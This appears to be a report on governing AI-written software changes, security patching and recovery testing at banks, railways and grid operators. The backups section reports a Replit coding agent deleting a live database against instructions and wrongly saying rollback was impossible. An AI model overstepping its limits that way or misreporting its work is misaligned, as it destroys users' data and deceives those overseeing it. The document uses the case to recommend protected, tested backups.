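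The reported rule is poor evidence of how companies control AI-written changes because its existence is disputed. The wiki incident is more useful, even as Amazon describes it. Labelling AI-written code would not have flagged the incident, because the tool gave advice rather than code. A change record should therefore also include whether anyone relied on a model's advice.

NDTV reports that Amazon tightened its controls with a 90-day "code safety reset", during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before release. The reset covered 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, so Amazon selected them by importance rather than by who had written the code.

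Amazon's engineering leaders want to judge engineers by long-term results for customers and the business, according to a memo to the company's software engineers published in October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). They call measures such as the amount of AI use or the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets could add cost and complexity. Jacobs had earlier reported a goal for 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least weekly.

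Amazon's October guidance is a change of emphasis more than a retreat from AI. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes it as putting results for customers ahead of AI use, but in the memo Amazon still urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible. The guidance covers what Amazon expects of its engineers, not who must approve a release.

### How well approval boards work

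Many companies send their riskier changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who decide whether a change may go ahead. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied these boards in *Implementing technology change* (2021), which examined more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019.

The boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some refused none all year. Yet 3.8 per cent of the nearly 68,000 major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. The FCA suggests that many boards coordinate changes, as flight controllers coordinate traffic, more than they check quality.

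There is no evidence in these figures that the boards can distinguish a defective change from a sound one. A board that refused one change in ten at random would also approve 90 per cent, and it would prevent about a tenth of the incidents. The boards may still be useful. Major changes are more complex and would probably fail more often with or without a board, and engineers may improve or withdraw a weak proposal because they expect questions.

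A company could directly measure how well its approvers catch defects by applying the idea of mutation testing to them. It could mix changes with known defects into the real proposals, count how many of the defective ones the approvers refuse, and withdraw the other defective ones before release.

Research on DevOps, in which developers and operators work closely together, is more critical of outside approval. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their changes were no less likely to fail. The book recommends peer review combined with automatic checks that reject bad changes.

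These results come from surveys in which people described their own organisations, and a company may have added approval steps because its systems were already fragile. The results are also weak evidence about independent safety assessors on railways, who examine a system's technical evidence in much greater depth than a board with a full agenda can. Even a thorough assessor needs a say in the decision, and MTR's assessor had none over the 2019 drills in Hong Kong.

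The FCA found higher success rates at firms that released smaller changes more often, and at firms whose governance had been in place for over a year. Small changes are easier to understand and withdraw, so the first result probably applies to AI-written changes too, provided the company does not release more of them than its staff can examine.

Suppliers are a weak point. Outside teams did over 30 per cent of the development work at the firms in the study, but most firms did not track changes by third parties. A bank that did not track these changes would not know whether a supplier had used a coding agent, and would apply its own approval rules only when the finished software arrived, if at all.

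### Review when output doubles

The FCA's data and *Accelerate* predate coding agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, and merging means accepting it. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

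| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output slightly more than doubled. The company merged roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

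The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that went without human review rose from 11% to about 32%, and the number of these grew roughly ninefold.

Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. After the target was announced, they received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. All changes got less human attention because there were so many more of them.

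He and colleagues interpret the stable rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the rates are only weak evidence that less review is safe. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. The study did not count defects or incidents. A program that charged the wrong fee on a rare type of payment could stay in use for months without affecting any of these measures. The company also sells online software, which is easier to correct than a railway interlocking.

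The pressure on reviewers may be lower in infrastructure, where many programs are old. AI use raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Studies of other projects disagree about whether AI-written changes receive less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

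*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost no changes without review, whether a person or an agent wrote them. The studies used different samples and measures, and their results may not apply to a bank or railway that requires approval for every change.

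The second study also found that projects that merged some work without review left 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates ranged from 8 to 14 per cent. Developers probably consider tests less risky because customers never run them. Treating tests this way would be a mistake in a control system, because a weakened test can let many later defects through.

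A company can avoid hurried reviews by limiting how many changes it accepts. Suppose five qualified engineers each have ten hours a week for review, and a proper review takes two hours. They can review 25 changes a week. If coding agents draft 60, the other 35 must wait, or the company must train more reviewers. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. For a railway or utility, these might include a new colour on a training screen but not a change to the tests for an interlocking.

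### Binding rules on changes

A legal duty to have controls does not ensure that they work. An SEC rule had required Knight to maintain controls against erroneous orders since July 2011, and Knight had assessed itself and concluded that it complied. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

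The main rules for European banks, European railways and the North American grid differ in what they protect and in how independent the check must be.

| Rule | Main duty | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial resilience regulation and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Record, assess, test, approve and verify every change | Those who approve must be independent of those who request or implement the change |
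| EU railway Regulation 402/2013 | Manage the risks of significant changes | An independent body assesses the risk management |
| NERC CIP-010, version 4 | Authorise changes to recorded software and check security controls | Not specified for the person who authorises a change |

The EU's financial resilience regulation, known as DORA, has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds the details, including a duty to plan how to abort a change or recover from one that fails. It also separates requesting a change from approving it. This rule suits AI-written changes because an engineer who asks a model for a change and then approves the result has done both, whoever counts as the author. The regulation does not require a record of the model or its instructions.

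Regulation 402/2013 covers technical, operational and organisational changes to railways. If a change affects safety, the company proposing it has to decide whether it is significant, unless a national rule already settles the question. The company considers the consequences of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how easily staff could monitor and reverse it. This approach is better than the Bank of England's in 2014, which gave most weight to size and cost. A significant change requires a full risk assessment and an independent assessment body. For other changes, the company has to keep documents that justify its decision.

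Two of these criteria could matter for AI-written changes. Novelty includes what is new to the organisation implementing the change, so a supplier's first AI-written route table might count as novel even if the station layout is ordinary. The regulation does not settle this, and a supplier could argue that only the finished table matters. The company must also consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant individually, so a coding agent that makes small changes easier to make could lead to a full assessment sooner.

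CIP-010 is a mandatory cybersecurity standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For the more important grid control systems, a company must record a baseline that includes the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise any change to that baseline and verify that the change has not weakened certain security controls. For the most important systems, it must also test those controls before the change goes live, where technically feasible.

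These checks concern security more than correct operation. The baseline does not list settings such as the frequency at which a relay disconnects customers. An AI-written change could set this frequency to 59.5 Hz instead of 59.3 Hz without altering the recorded software or any security control. A utility needs its own engineering procedure to catch such an error.

None of the three has separate requirements for AI-written code. In December 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. This voluntary guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular use is justified, test it and keep people able to intervene. It mainly addresses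 AI that forms part of an operator's systems, so it is less useful for a conventional PLC program that a model drafted in a supplier's office.

A company can write the missing requirements into its supplier contracts. A utility, for example, could require suppliers to disclose which changes an AI model drafted, keep a record of the model's version and instructions, and name the person who approved the frozen copy. Without these terms, it may receive a correctly documented update but be unable to trace, after a failure, which of its other programs came from the same model.

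## Urgent security patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break into a system or disrupt it, and a security patch is a change that removes the flaw. Careful change control takes time, and attackers may exploit a vulnerability before the patch is installed. AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than people did, so operators have to install patches sooner and more often. But each patch changes a working system and can fail like any other change.

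### More flaws and less time

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives two examples of the increase. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, usually reports fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. Its May update covered 26, and AI models scanning its code had found most of them.

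The number of patches may grow more slowly than the number of vulnerabilities, because a supplier can fix many vulnerabilities in one patch. The customer then has one patch to install, but it changes more of the program and is harder to test.

Attackers can also use a patch to work out what the flaw was, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. They can then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. AI helps them do this within hours, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). An operator's time to respond may therefore start when the supplier releases the patch.

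After a flaw is found, engineers have to confirm that it is real, identify the affected systems, obtain or write a patch, test it and install it. Financial firms reported, in interviews and other contacts for the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, that genuine findings put considerable pressure on their engineers even after experts had dismissed many false ones. The FCA names patch testing and emergency change controls among the possible bottlenecks. Firms also told it that AI models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so postponing fixes for every low-rated flaw is risky.

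A language model can also draft the patch, but this speeds up only that step. Suppose an attacker can crash a payment program by sending it an overlong message, and a model adds a limit of 1,000 characters. The attack no longer works, so the security test passes. But the program now also rejects genuine payments with long addresses, and only a regression test with realistic messages would reveal this.

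### British guidance in 2026

The Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In the statement, they tell banks and other firms to fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate, and to limit the operational risks of doing so. The statement creates no new expectations and does not explain how to balance speed against those risks.

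That same month, Sam Woods, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, called patching "the main driver of outages" in the financial system, CNA reported. The article gives no supporting figures. Even if he was right, a patch need not be riskier than other changes. For example, if a bank installs 1,000 patches a year and 0.5 per cent of them fail, it will have five failures. If it also carries out 20 large migrations and a tenth of them fail, it will have two failures from migrations, although each migration is 20 times as likely to fail as a patch.

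The Bank of England considers three scenarios in its July report. In the best one, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, but some of the fixes cause outages. In the second, a failure or an attack at a shared supplier disrupts several institutions at once. In the worst, known flaws accumulate, and firms may have to act before properly testing their patches. All three involve much faster and more frequent patching, which the Bank expects "will increase the rate of errors and risk of operational disruption".

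Two days after the report, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), wrote to Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He warned that the volume of patching could become a risk to the whole financial system even if nobody used AI maliciously. He also cited Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May. Many of these may be false alarms, but somebody has to check them. Bailey's warning is a forecast, since neither his letter nor the July report counts outages that such patching has already caused.

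The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank and the industry body UK Finance co-chair, issued more practical guidance in June. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), the guidance indicates that the time to fix a flaw may have to shrink from weeks to days. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) summarises it as saying that firms should agree on emergency procedures in advance, plan coordinated patching across connected systems, and use other protections where they cannot patch immediately.

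The guidance also asks firms to set out the trade-off between security and keeping services available. For example, a bank's board could decide beforehand that staff may take the mobile app offline for an hour at midday to install an urgent patch. Otherwise, an engineer might have to make that decision alone during an emergency.

In November the regulators published further non-binding practices. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that they encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which avoids a restart and does not interrupt the service. The patch itself may still be wrong. The regulators also want firms to check continuously for weaknesses, starting with the systems that outsiders can reach. They accept AI for this work but warn that it can give different results when it repeats the same assessment,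 so firms need to validate its output.

### Patch now or test first

A simple calculation can help an operator decide whether to test a patch before installing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack would cost 100 units and that an unpatched system has a 0.1 per cent chance of suffering one each day. Suppose also that a failed patch would cost 40 units, and that ten days of testing would reduce the chance of failure from 2 to 0.5 per cent.

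Waiting ten days adds an average loss of 10 × 0.001 × 100 = 1.0. Testing reduces the average loss by (0.02 − 0.005) × 40 = 0.6. Waiting adds more loss than testing prevents, so the operator should patch immediately.

Now suppose engineers can isolate the system, for instance by blocking all connections from outside the company. If this cuts the daily chance of an attack to 0.02 per cent, the expected loss over the ten days is only 0.2, and the operator should test the patch first.

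| Choice | Average cost of attacks | Average cost of failed patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch now | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test for ten days | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Isolate, then test for ten days | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Isolation also does harm, because customers or remote staff may lose access. If that harm is greater than 0.4, patching immediately is the better choice again.

A shorter test may also be worthwhile. Without isolation, each day of waiting adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the full test would be worthwhile only if it took less than six days. But if the first two days of testing reduced the chance of failure to 1 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.2 from attacks and 0.4 from failures. The total of 0.6 is lower than the expected loss from patching immediately. Engineers should therefore start with the tests most likely to find a serious failure.

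An operator can estimate the chance of failure from its own records, or start from the FCA's incident rate of 1.6 per cent for all changes. Many of those incidents would be much less serious than the failure in this example, however. The chance of an attack is harder to estimate, especially while AI is changing it. In the example, the right choice changes when the daily chance of an attack crosses 0.06 per cent, and few companies could tell whether their own figure is 0.03 or 0.3 per cent.

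The calculation also treats each company separately. If hundreds of companies install the same faulty patch on the same morning, a failed payment or flight is harder to replace, because the alternatives have failed too.

### CrowdStrike and the case against haste

The American company CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike released such updates quickly to protect customers against new methods of attack. This is similar to the reason for releasing an urgent patch, although the rules did not fix a vulnerability.

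One new rule used a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory it was not allowed to use. The program ran in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's automatic check did not catch the mistake because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

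CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download a correction, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand. The failure disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

Customers could delay new versions of the program but not detection rules, which CrowdStrike treated as data and sent to everyone at once. A staged release would have limited the damage, because the computers crashed almost immediately. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these rules and given customers more control over them.

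With the earlier numbers, a short delay can reduce the average damage. Suppose a supplier sends a patch to 5 per cent of the computers and waits one day before sending it to the rest. If damage is proportional to the number of computers, a failure in the first group does 2 units of damage instead of 40. The average damage from failures falls from 0.8 to 0.04, and the extra day of exposure to attack adds about 0.1. This assumes that every failure appears in the first group within a day. If only half of them do, the total is about 0.5, which is still less than the damage from patching every computer immediately.

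The case against delay is also strong. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows vulnerability in March 2017, and in May the WannaCry attack exploited it, disrupting at least 80 hospital and other health trusts in England and the information screens at German railway stations. Organisations had had about two months to test and install the patch, far longer than the waits in the calculation above.

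AI probably makes such delays more dangerous. A company has to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. The Bank of England also reports evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed models, and that users can often easily remove the models' safeguards. Restricting access to the best models may therefore give defenders only a little extra time.

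The Bank notes, however, that tests by Britain's AI Security Institute did not include active defenders, so they do not show that AI can reliably attack a well-defended system on its own. It is uncertain whether any particular company will be attacked, but a company that patches every week risks breaking its own system each time.

Faults at shared suppliers are another reason for caution. The Bank's next report, in November, cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

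Delaying a security patch is probably more dangerous than rushing it if anyone on the internet can reach the system and the operator can install the patch in stages. Rushing is often the greater danger for systems that attackers cannot easily reach, as is meant to be the case for many railway and utility controllers.

### Why controllers seldom get patches

Installing a patch on a PLC often means restarting it, and during the restart the pump or valve it controls either stops or has to be operated by hand. A water company may be able to do this only a few times a year, when demand is low and a second pump is available. Engineers may also have to visit each site, and they may have no spare PLC on which to test the patch first.

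On a railway, even a patch that does not change the signalling logic can cast doubt on an interlocking's safety evidence. A patch to the operating system, for example, could change how quickly the program responds or how it starts after a power cut. The supplier then has to show that the existing evidence still applies, and an independent assessor may have to review the supplier's argument. Operators usually wait for the supplier's approval, because installing a patch without it could invalidate the evidence or the support contract.

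Controllers can stay in service for 20 or 30 years, often longer than their suppliers provide patches. The AI models that find flaws in current software can also find flaws in this older software, but there may be nobody left to fix them.

Patching a controller may also achieve less than patching a bank's systems. Many controllers use old communication protocols, such as Modbus in its basic form, that do not check who sent a command. An attacker who reaches such a controller can make it open a valve without exploiting a software flaw. Preventing this requires keeping attackers from reaching the controller, even if its software is fully patched.

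Utilities and railways therefore rely heavily on isolation. They divide their networks into zones and use firewalls to allow only the necessary messages between them. A one-way gateway can send pump readings to the office while physically preventing any message from coming back. Staff can also keep remote access off except when a supplier needs it. Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks changes to the program, but someone has to turn it back to the locked position after each authorised change. In 2017 attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant where the switch was in the programming position.

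Some regulators accept such measures as an alternative. For the more important grid control systems in North America, the CIP-007 standard requires utilities to check for new security patches at least every 35 days. Within another 35 days, they must install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, recommends separating networks and restricting access where an institution cannot patch immediately.

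Banks can isolate some old internal systems, but a payment system has to exchange messages with other institutions, so cutting its connections to stop an attack might also stop payments. A&O Shearman warns that taking systems offline can interrupt an important service for longer than the firm providing it has said it can tolerate. A bank may instead use a filter meant to block only the messages that exploit a flaw. The filter is another change and may block genuine payments, but staff can usually remove it faster than they can reverse a patch.

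Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. A supplier may leave a modem connected after a repair, or an engineer may plug in an infected laptop. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. Patching an isolated controller involves a similar risk, because somebody has to bring the file in from outside.

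An operator that postpones a patch because a system is isolated should therefore test the isolation, for example by trying to reach the controller from the office network. In the earlier calculation, if a forgotten connection kept the daily chance of an attack at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss from the ten-day wait would be five times the operator's estimate.

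## Recovery testing

Some patches and AI-written changes will fail however carefully a company tests them. Staff then have to notice the failure, decide whether to withdraw the change, restore the software and its data, and find out what happened to every payment or command in the meantime. In recovery testing, staff rehearse these steps and time them against the recovery time objective, the longest interruption a service is designed to allow.

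### Four ways to restore a service

| Method | What staff do | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return to the previous version | The old version cannot use data that the new one has changed |
| Repair by a further change | Correct the fault in the new version | The correction is also faulty, or nobody knows the cause yet |
| Second site | Move the service to other computers | Those computers run the same faulty version |
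| Manual operation | Work by telephone, on paper or at the equipment | Too few people know how to do it |

Fixing a fault with a further change can be the best choice when engineers know the cause and the fault has not damaged any data. T2, the system that settles large payments between banks in the euro area, had such a fault on 24 November 2025. According to Körner (2026), in *Operational matters*, a new release had changed the format of one component's log messages to make them easier to read. The new format used so much processing capacity that other work had to wait. Staff stopped the process after about four hours, and an emergency fix removed the new format late the next evening. A coding agent asked to tidy up log messages could easily make the same mistake, and a reviewer might approve the change because it looks harmless.

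Restoring a service does not always remove the cause of the outage. The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026) reports that the same software update led to outages of the T2 payment system on 29 June and 6 July 2026. The second lasted about 40 minutes.

Switching to a second site does not remove a faulty update, because operators normally install each update at both sites so that either can take over. They could leave the second site on the old version for a few days, but the old version would then have to read all the data the new one writes, and the second site would go without the latest security patches.

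Manual operation requires enough staff, as well as skilled staff. Suppose a faulty change stops the automatic control of 40 pumping stations, and one person can look after two stations by hand. The company needs 20 people. If it has only eight on duty, 24 stations are left unstaffed. A rehearsal at a single station would not reveal this shortage.

### Data that the faulty version has changed

Suppose a bank installs an AI-written change at 09:00, and the new program charges some customers a fee twice. Staff notice at 11:00 and reinstall the old program within minutes. The old program is correct, but the balances it uses are still wrong. It may refuse payments that customers can afford, and it will calculate that night's interest on the wrong amounts.

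Restoring the 09:00 copy of the database would correct the fees but erase two hours of genuine payments. The bank can instead load the 09:00 balances into a separate copy of the system and run the morning's payment instructions through the old program there. It then compares the results with the live accounts and corrects each difference. This works only if the bank stored the instructions before the faulty program processed them. Settled payments are final, so the separate system must also have no connection that could send them again.

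After a rollback, the old program may also be unable to read the new program's data correctly. Suppose a water company lengthens its pump codes from four characters to six, and the old program reads only the first four. Pumps A10101 and A10102 then both become A101, and a command for one may start the other. Engineers can avoid this by storing both the old and new codes until they are sure they will not need to roll back.

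A realistic recovery rehearsal starts from the conditions a faulty version would leave behind, such as a low tank, a wrong balance or a half-finished batch of payments, because reinstalling the program does not correct them. *TARGET Services incidents in 2020 and ECB response* (Katsalirou, 2021) lists a real example from May 2020, an incident that created negative balances in T2S, the euro area's system for settling securities trades.

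### A rehearsal with a two-hour limit

Suppose a settlement system has a recovery time objective of two hours and its operator rehearses the withdrawal of a faulty change.

| Step | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detect the fault | 40 | 40 |
| Managers decide to withdraw the change | 30 | 70 |
| Engineers restore the old version and its data | 45 | 115 |
| Staff reconcile the records | 60 | 175 |

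The rehearsal misses its time limit by 55 minutes, although the restoration worked. The old version starts five minutes before the limit, but the system cannot safely reopen until someone has checked that the balances are right. A team that stopped timing when the old version started would wrongly record a pass.

Faster computers would not be enough, because the other steps would take 130 minutes even if restoration were instant. The operator could meet the limit by detecting the fault in 10 minutes, perhaps with an automatic comparison of payments in and out, and by agreeing beforehand on a rule that lets the shift manager withdraw a change within five minutes. The total would then be exactly 120 minutes, with no margin.

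Many rehearsals begin with an announcement that the system has failed, so they do not test whether the failure would be detected. It is better to introduce a fault without telling the staff on duty what it is or when it will occur. If this would be unsafe on the live system, the test should use a copy.

A real outage of TARGET2, the predecessor of T2, followed a similar pattern. According to *TARGET2 incident on 11 August 2020* (Debeaumont, 2020), the system lost its network connection at 13:09, and the crisis managers held their first call at 13:55. Staff then tried several times to restore service at the main site. At 15:35, 146 minutes after the failure, the managers decided to switch to the second site in the same region. The switch itself took 68 minutes and was complete at 16:43. Katsalirou puts the whole outage at six hours, so the switch evidently did not end the disruption.

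The repair of the main site may have seemed about to succeed, which would have tempted staff to delay preparing the second site. An operator can limit this temptation by setting a time, such as 30 minutes after the failure, when staff start preparing the second site even if the repair looks promising.

### RBS, June 2012

Most banks update their accounts overnight in a batch, a long series of jobs that must run in the right order. A program called a batch scheduler queues the jobs. On Sunday 17 June 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland group (RBS) upgraded the scheduler for two of its banks, NatWest and Ulster Bank, because the software's supplier could no longer support the old version well enough.

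According to the Financial Conduct Authority's final notice of November 2014, the new version used an unusually large amount of processing capacity on Monday night, and several batches failed. Specialists reran them by hand, and the whole batch finished that night. On Tuesday the technical team withdrew the upgrade, which must have seemed the cautious choice.

The team had tested rolling back Version 2, which was compatible with Version 1. But it had installed Version 2A, which contained an additional patch and was not compatible with Version 1. After the rollback, many jobs never appeared in the queues, and unprocessed work piled up. The earlier test had also used too little data to resemble a normal night's workload.

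Staff loaded the missing jobs by hand and had nearly finished NatWest's Tuesday batch by Wednesday morning. Ulster Bank's backlog had grown to more than a day by Thursday, so one day's batch started before the previous one had ended, and the two interfered with each other. RBS's own accounts had a separate scheduler but relied on information from the other two banks, so the failure affected them too.

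The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the United Kingdom. Cash machines mostly worked but showed old balances, so some people could not withdraw their own money and others risked overdrawing. The banks allowed debit card purchases of up to £200 while the balances were unreliable. Most RBS and NatWest systems recovered by 26 June, but Ulster Bank's took until 10 July.

The rollback left the system unable to finish its work, which it could still do, slowly, with the upgrade in place. Keeping the upgrade might also have ended badly, since it had already caused problems for a night. The group's continuity policy had focused on the loss of an entire data centre, which is rarer than a software fault and requires different preparations. Its auditors had examined the scheduler's rollback procedures in 2010 but could not fully test the controls, because staff had not recorded the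 steps they took in earlier rollbacks. The auditors left this out of their final report.

The FCA fined the banks £42 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (2014) fined them another £14 million, its first financial penalty. The banks also paid about £70 million in compensation to British customers. RBS has since separated the work among four schedulers, so one failure is less likely to affect several banks (RBS, 2014). The separation would help less if staff installed the same faulty version on all four in one night.

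A coding agent can produce several revisions of a change in an afternoon, which makes it easier to repeat the mistake with Version 2A. The record of the withdrawal test should therefore include the approved file's hash. If the hashes differ, nobody has tested withdrawing the version that is about to go live.

### T2, February 2025

On 27 February 2025, a storage device failed at the main site of the euro area's settlement systems. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, a critical component and the mechanism that should have replaced it failed at the same time, and the manufacturer knew of no earlier case. No software change was involved, but the recovery shows how much harm a wrong diagnosis can do.

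Staff first suspected a database fault, so they delayed the switch to the second site to carry out precautionary checks, and services resumed only after 18:00. The caution was reasonable because a second site usually holds a continuously updated copy of the data, and damage to the database could have spread to that copy. If staff had known that only hardware was at fault, they could have switched much earlier.

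*On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, reports that the disruption began at 08:07 for T2S and 10:15 for T2. These times are consistent with the durations in Körner (2026), *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays*, which are 10 hours for T2S and 8 hours for T2. The annual report swaps the two durations, apparently by mistake.

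As in London in 2014, the operators kept the systems open late, this time until midnight. Clearstream's *T2S* (2025), a securities depository's notice to customers, said the deadline for exchanging securities against payment had moved from 16:00 to 22:00. Some participants could not delay their own systems to match, according to the post-mortem report that Körner quotes. A later deadline is of limited use to a bank whose overnight batch processing starts at its usual hour. European Pensions' *Pensions sector among least affected by major ICT incidents in 2025* reports that some salary and pension payments arrived late.

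TARGET2 had also failed in October 2020, for a different reason. Finextra's *ECB told to fix crisis management, comms and disaster recovery* reports that the ECB blamed a software defect at an outside supplier. *TARGET2 incident on 23 October 2020* (Erl, 2020) shows that the system became unavailable at 14:40 and that staff spent hours trying to start the second site in Germany. They gave up at 20:30 and completed a switch to a site in Italy at 22:30. The separate contingency system for urgent payments was also unavailable. The backup arrangements themselves had failed, unlike in 2025, when the second site worked once staff decided to use it.

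The ECB drew up 20 actions after the 2025 outage and had carried out most of them by the end of that year. On 11 March 2026 it tested ECONS II, the contingency system that settles very urgent payments while T2 is down. The test ran in the live environment from 09:00 to 15:00, and the most important banks had to take part. The ECB's *Operational matters* (2026) reports that every procedure worked, although minor technical problems slightly delayed the opening and closing.

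The trial is much better evidence than a written plan, particularly given that the contingency system was absent in 2020. But participants had known the date for at least three weeks, so the trial could not show how quickly anyone would detect a failure or decide to start ECONS II. It also did not test the switch to the second site, which precautionary checks had delayed in 2025.

### Backups that an agent cannot delete

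In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

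An agent that holds the credentials to delete a database can do so even if it has been told to leave the database alone. Lemkin could recover because a usable copy had survived. In many companies, the account that administers a database can also delete its backups, so an agent with that account could destroy both within seconds. At least one set of backups should belong to a separate account that the agent cannot use, on storage where copies cannot be deleted or overwritten before a fixed date.

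A company can check that an AI agent is unable to delete backups by trying to delete a test backup with the agent's own credentials. Staff should then restore the backup on a separate computer and run the application on it, because an untested backup may be incomplete or unreadable. They should rely on the result of that test rather than on an agent's statement about what can be restored.

How long the company keeps its backups also matters. If it keeps nightly copies for 14 days and an AI-written change has been rounding fees wrongly for 20 days, every remaining copy contains the error. Keeping one copy a month for a year would provide correct balances to start from, although staff would have a lot to reconcile.

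### What the rules require

The two-hour limit comes from the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which international committees of central banks and securities regulators published in 2012. It applies to shared systems such as T2, not to individual banks. The rules for grids and railways differ in whether they set a time limit and what operators must rehearse.

| System | Time limit | Required rehearsal |
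|---|---|---|
| Payment and settlement systems | Critical computers resume within two hours, and settlement finishes the same day | Regular tests |
| North American grid control centres (NERC EOP-008) | Backup functions take over within two hours | A test every year, including at least two hours on the backup |
| Restarting a North American grid (NERC EOP-005) | None | A check of the plan every five years and a test of each starting power station every three |
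| European railways (Regulation 2019/773) | None | No fixed interval |

The financial principles require operators to design their systems to resume within two hours, but don't require them to reopen by then if the accounts are unreliable. In 2016 the same committees advised operators hit by a cyberattack to use their judgement about restarting if a restart could spread the damage. An operator with a faulty AI-written change faces the same choice, since the accounts may be wrong even though the computers are running.

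EOP-008 requires that a grid's main and backup control functions do not depend on each other, but it allows both to run the same software. In 2003 FirstEnergy's stalled alarm process moved to a backup server, which failed within minutes. A backup control centre that shares the main centre's software defect could pass an annual test that simulates only the loss of a building.

### Restarting a grid or a railway

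After a complete blackout, most power stations cannot start on their own because their pumps and fans need electricity. Operators begin with a few that can, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with batteries or a diesel generator. Each of these energises a line to a larger station, which then starts its own machines. Operators connect customers in small blocks to keep each separately powered section, or island, stable, and later join the islands.

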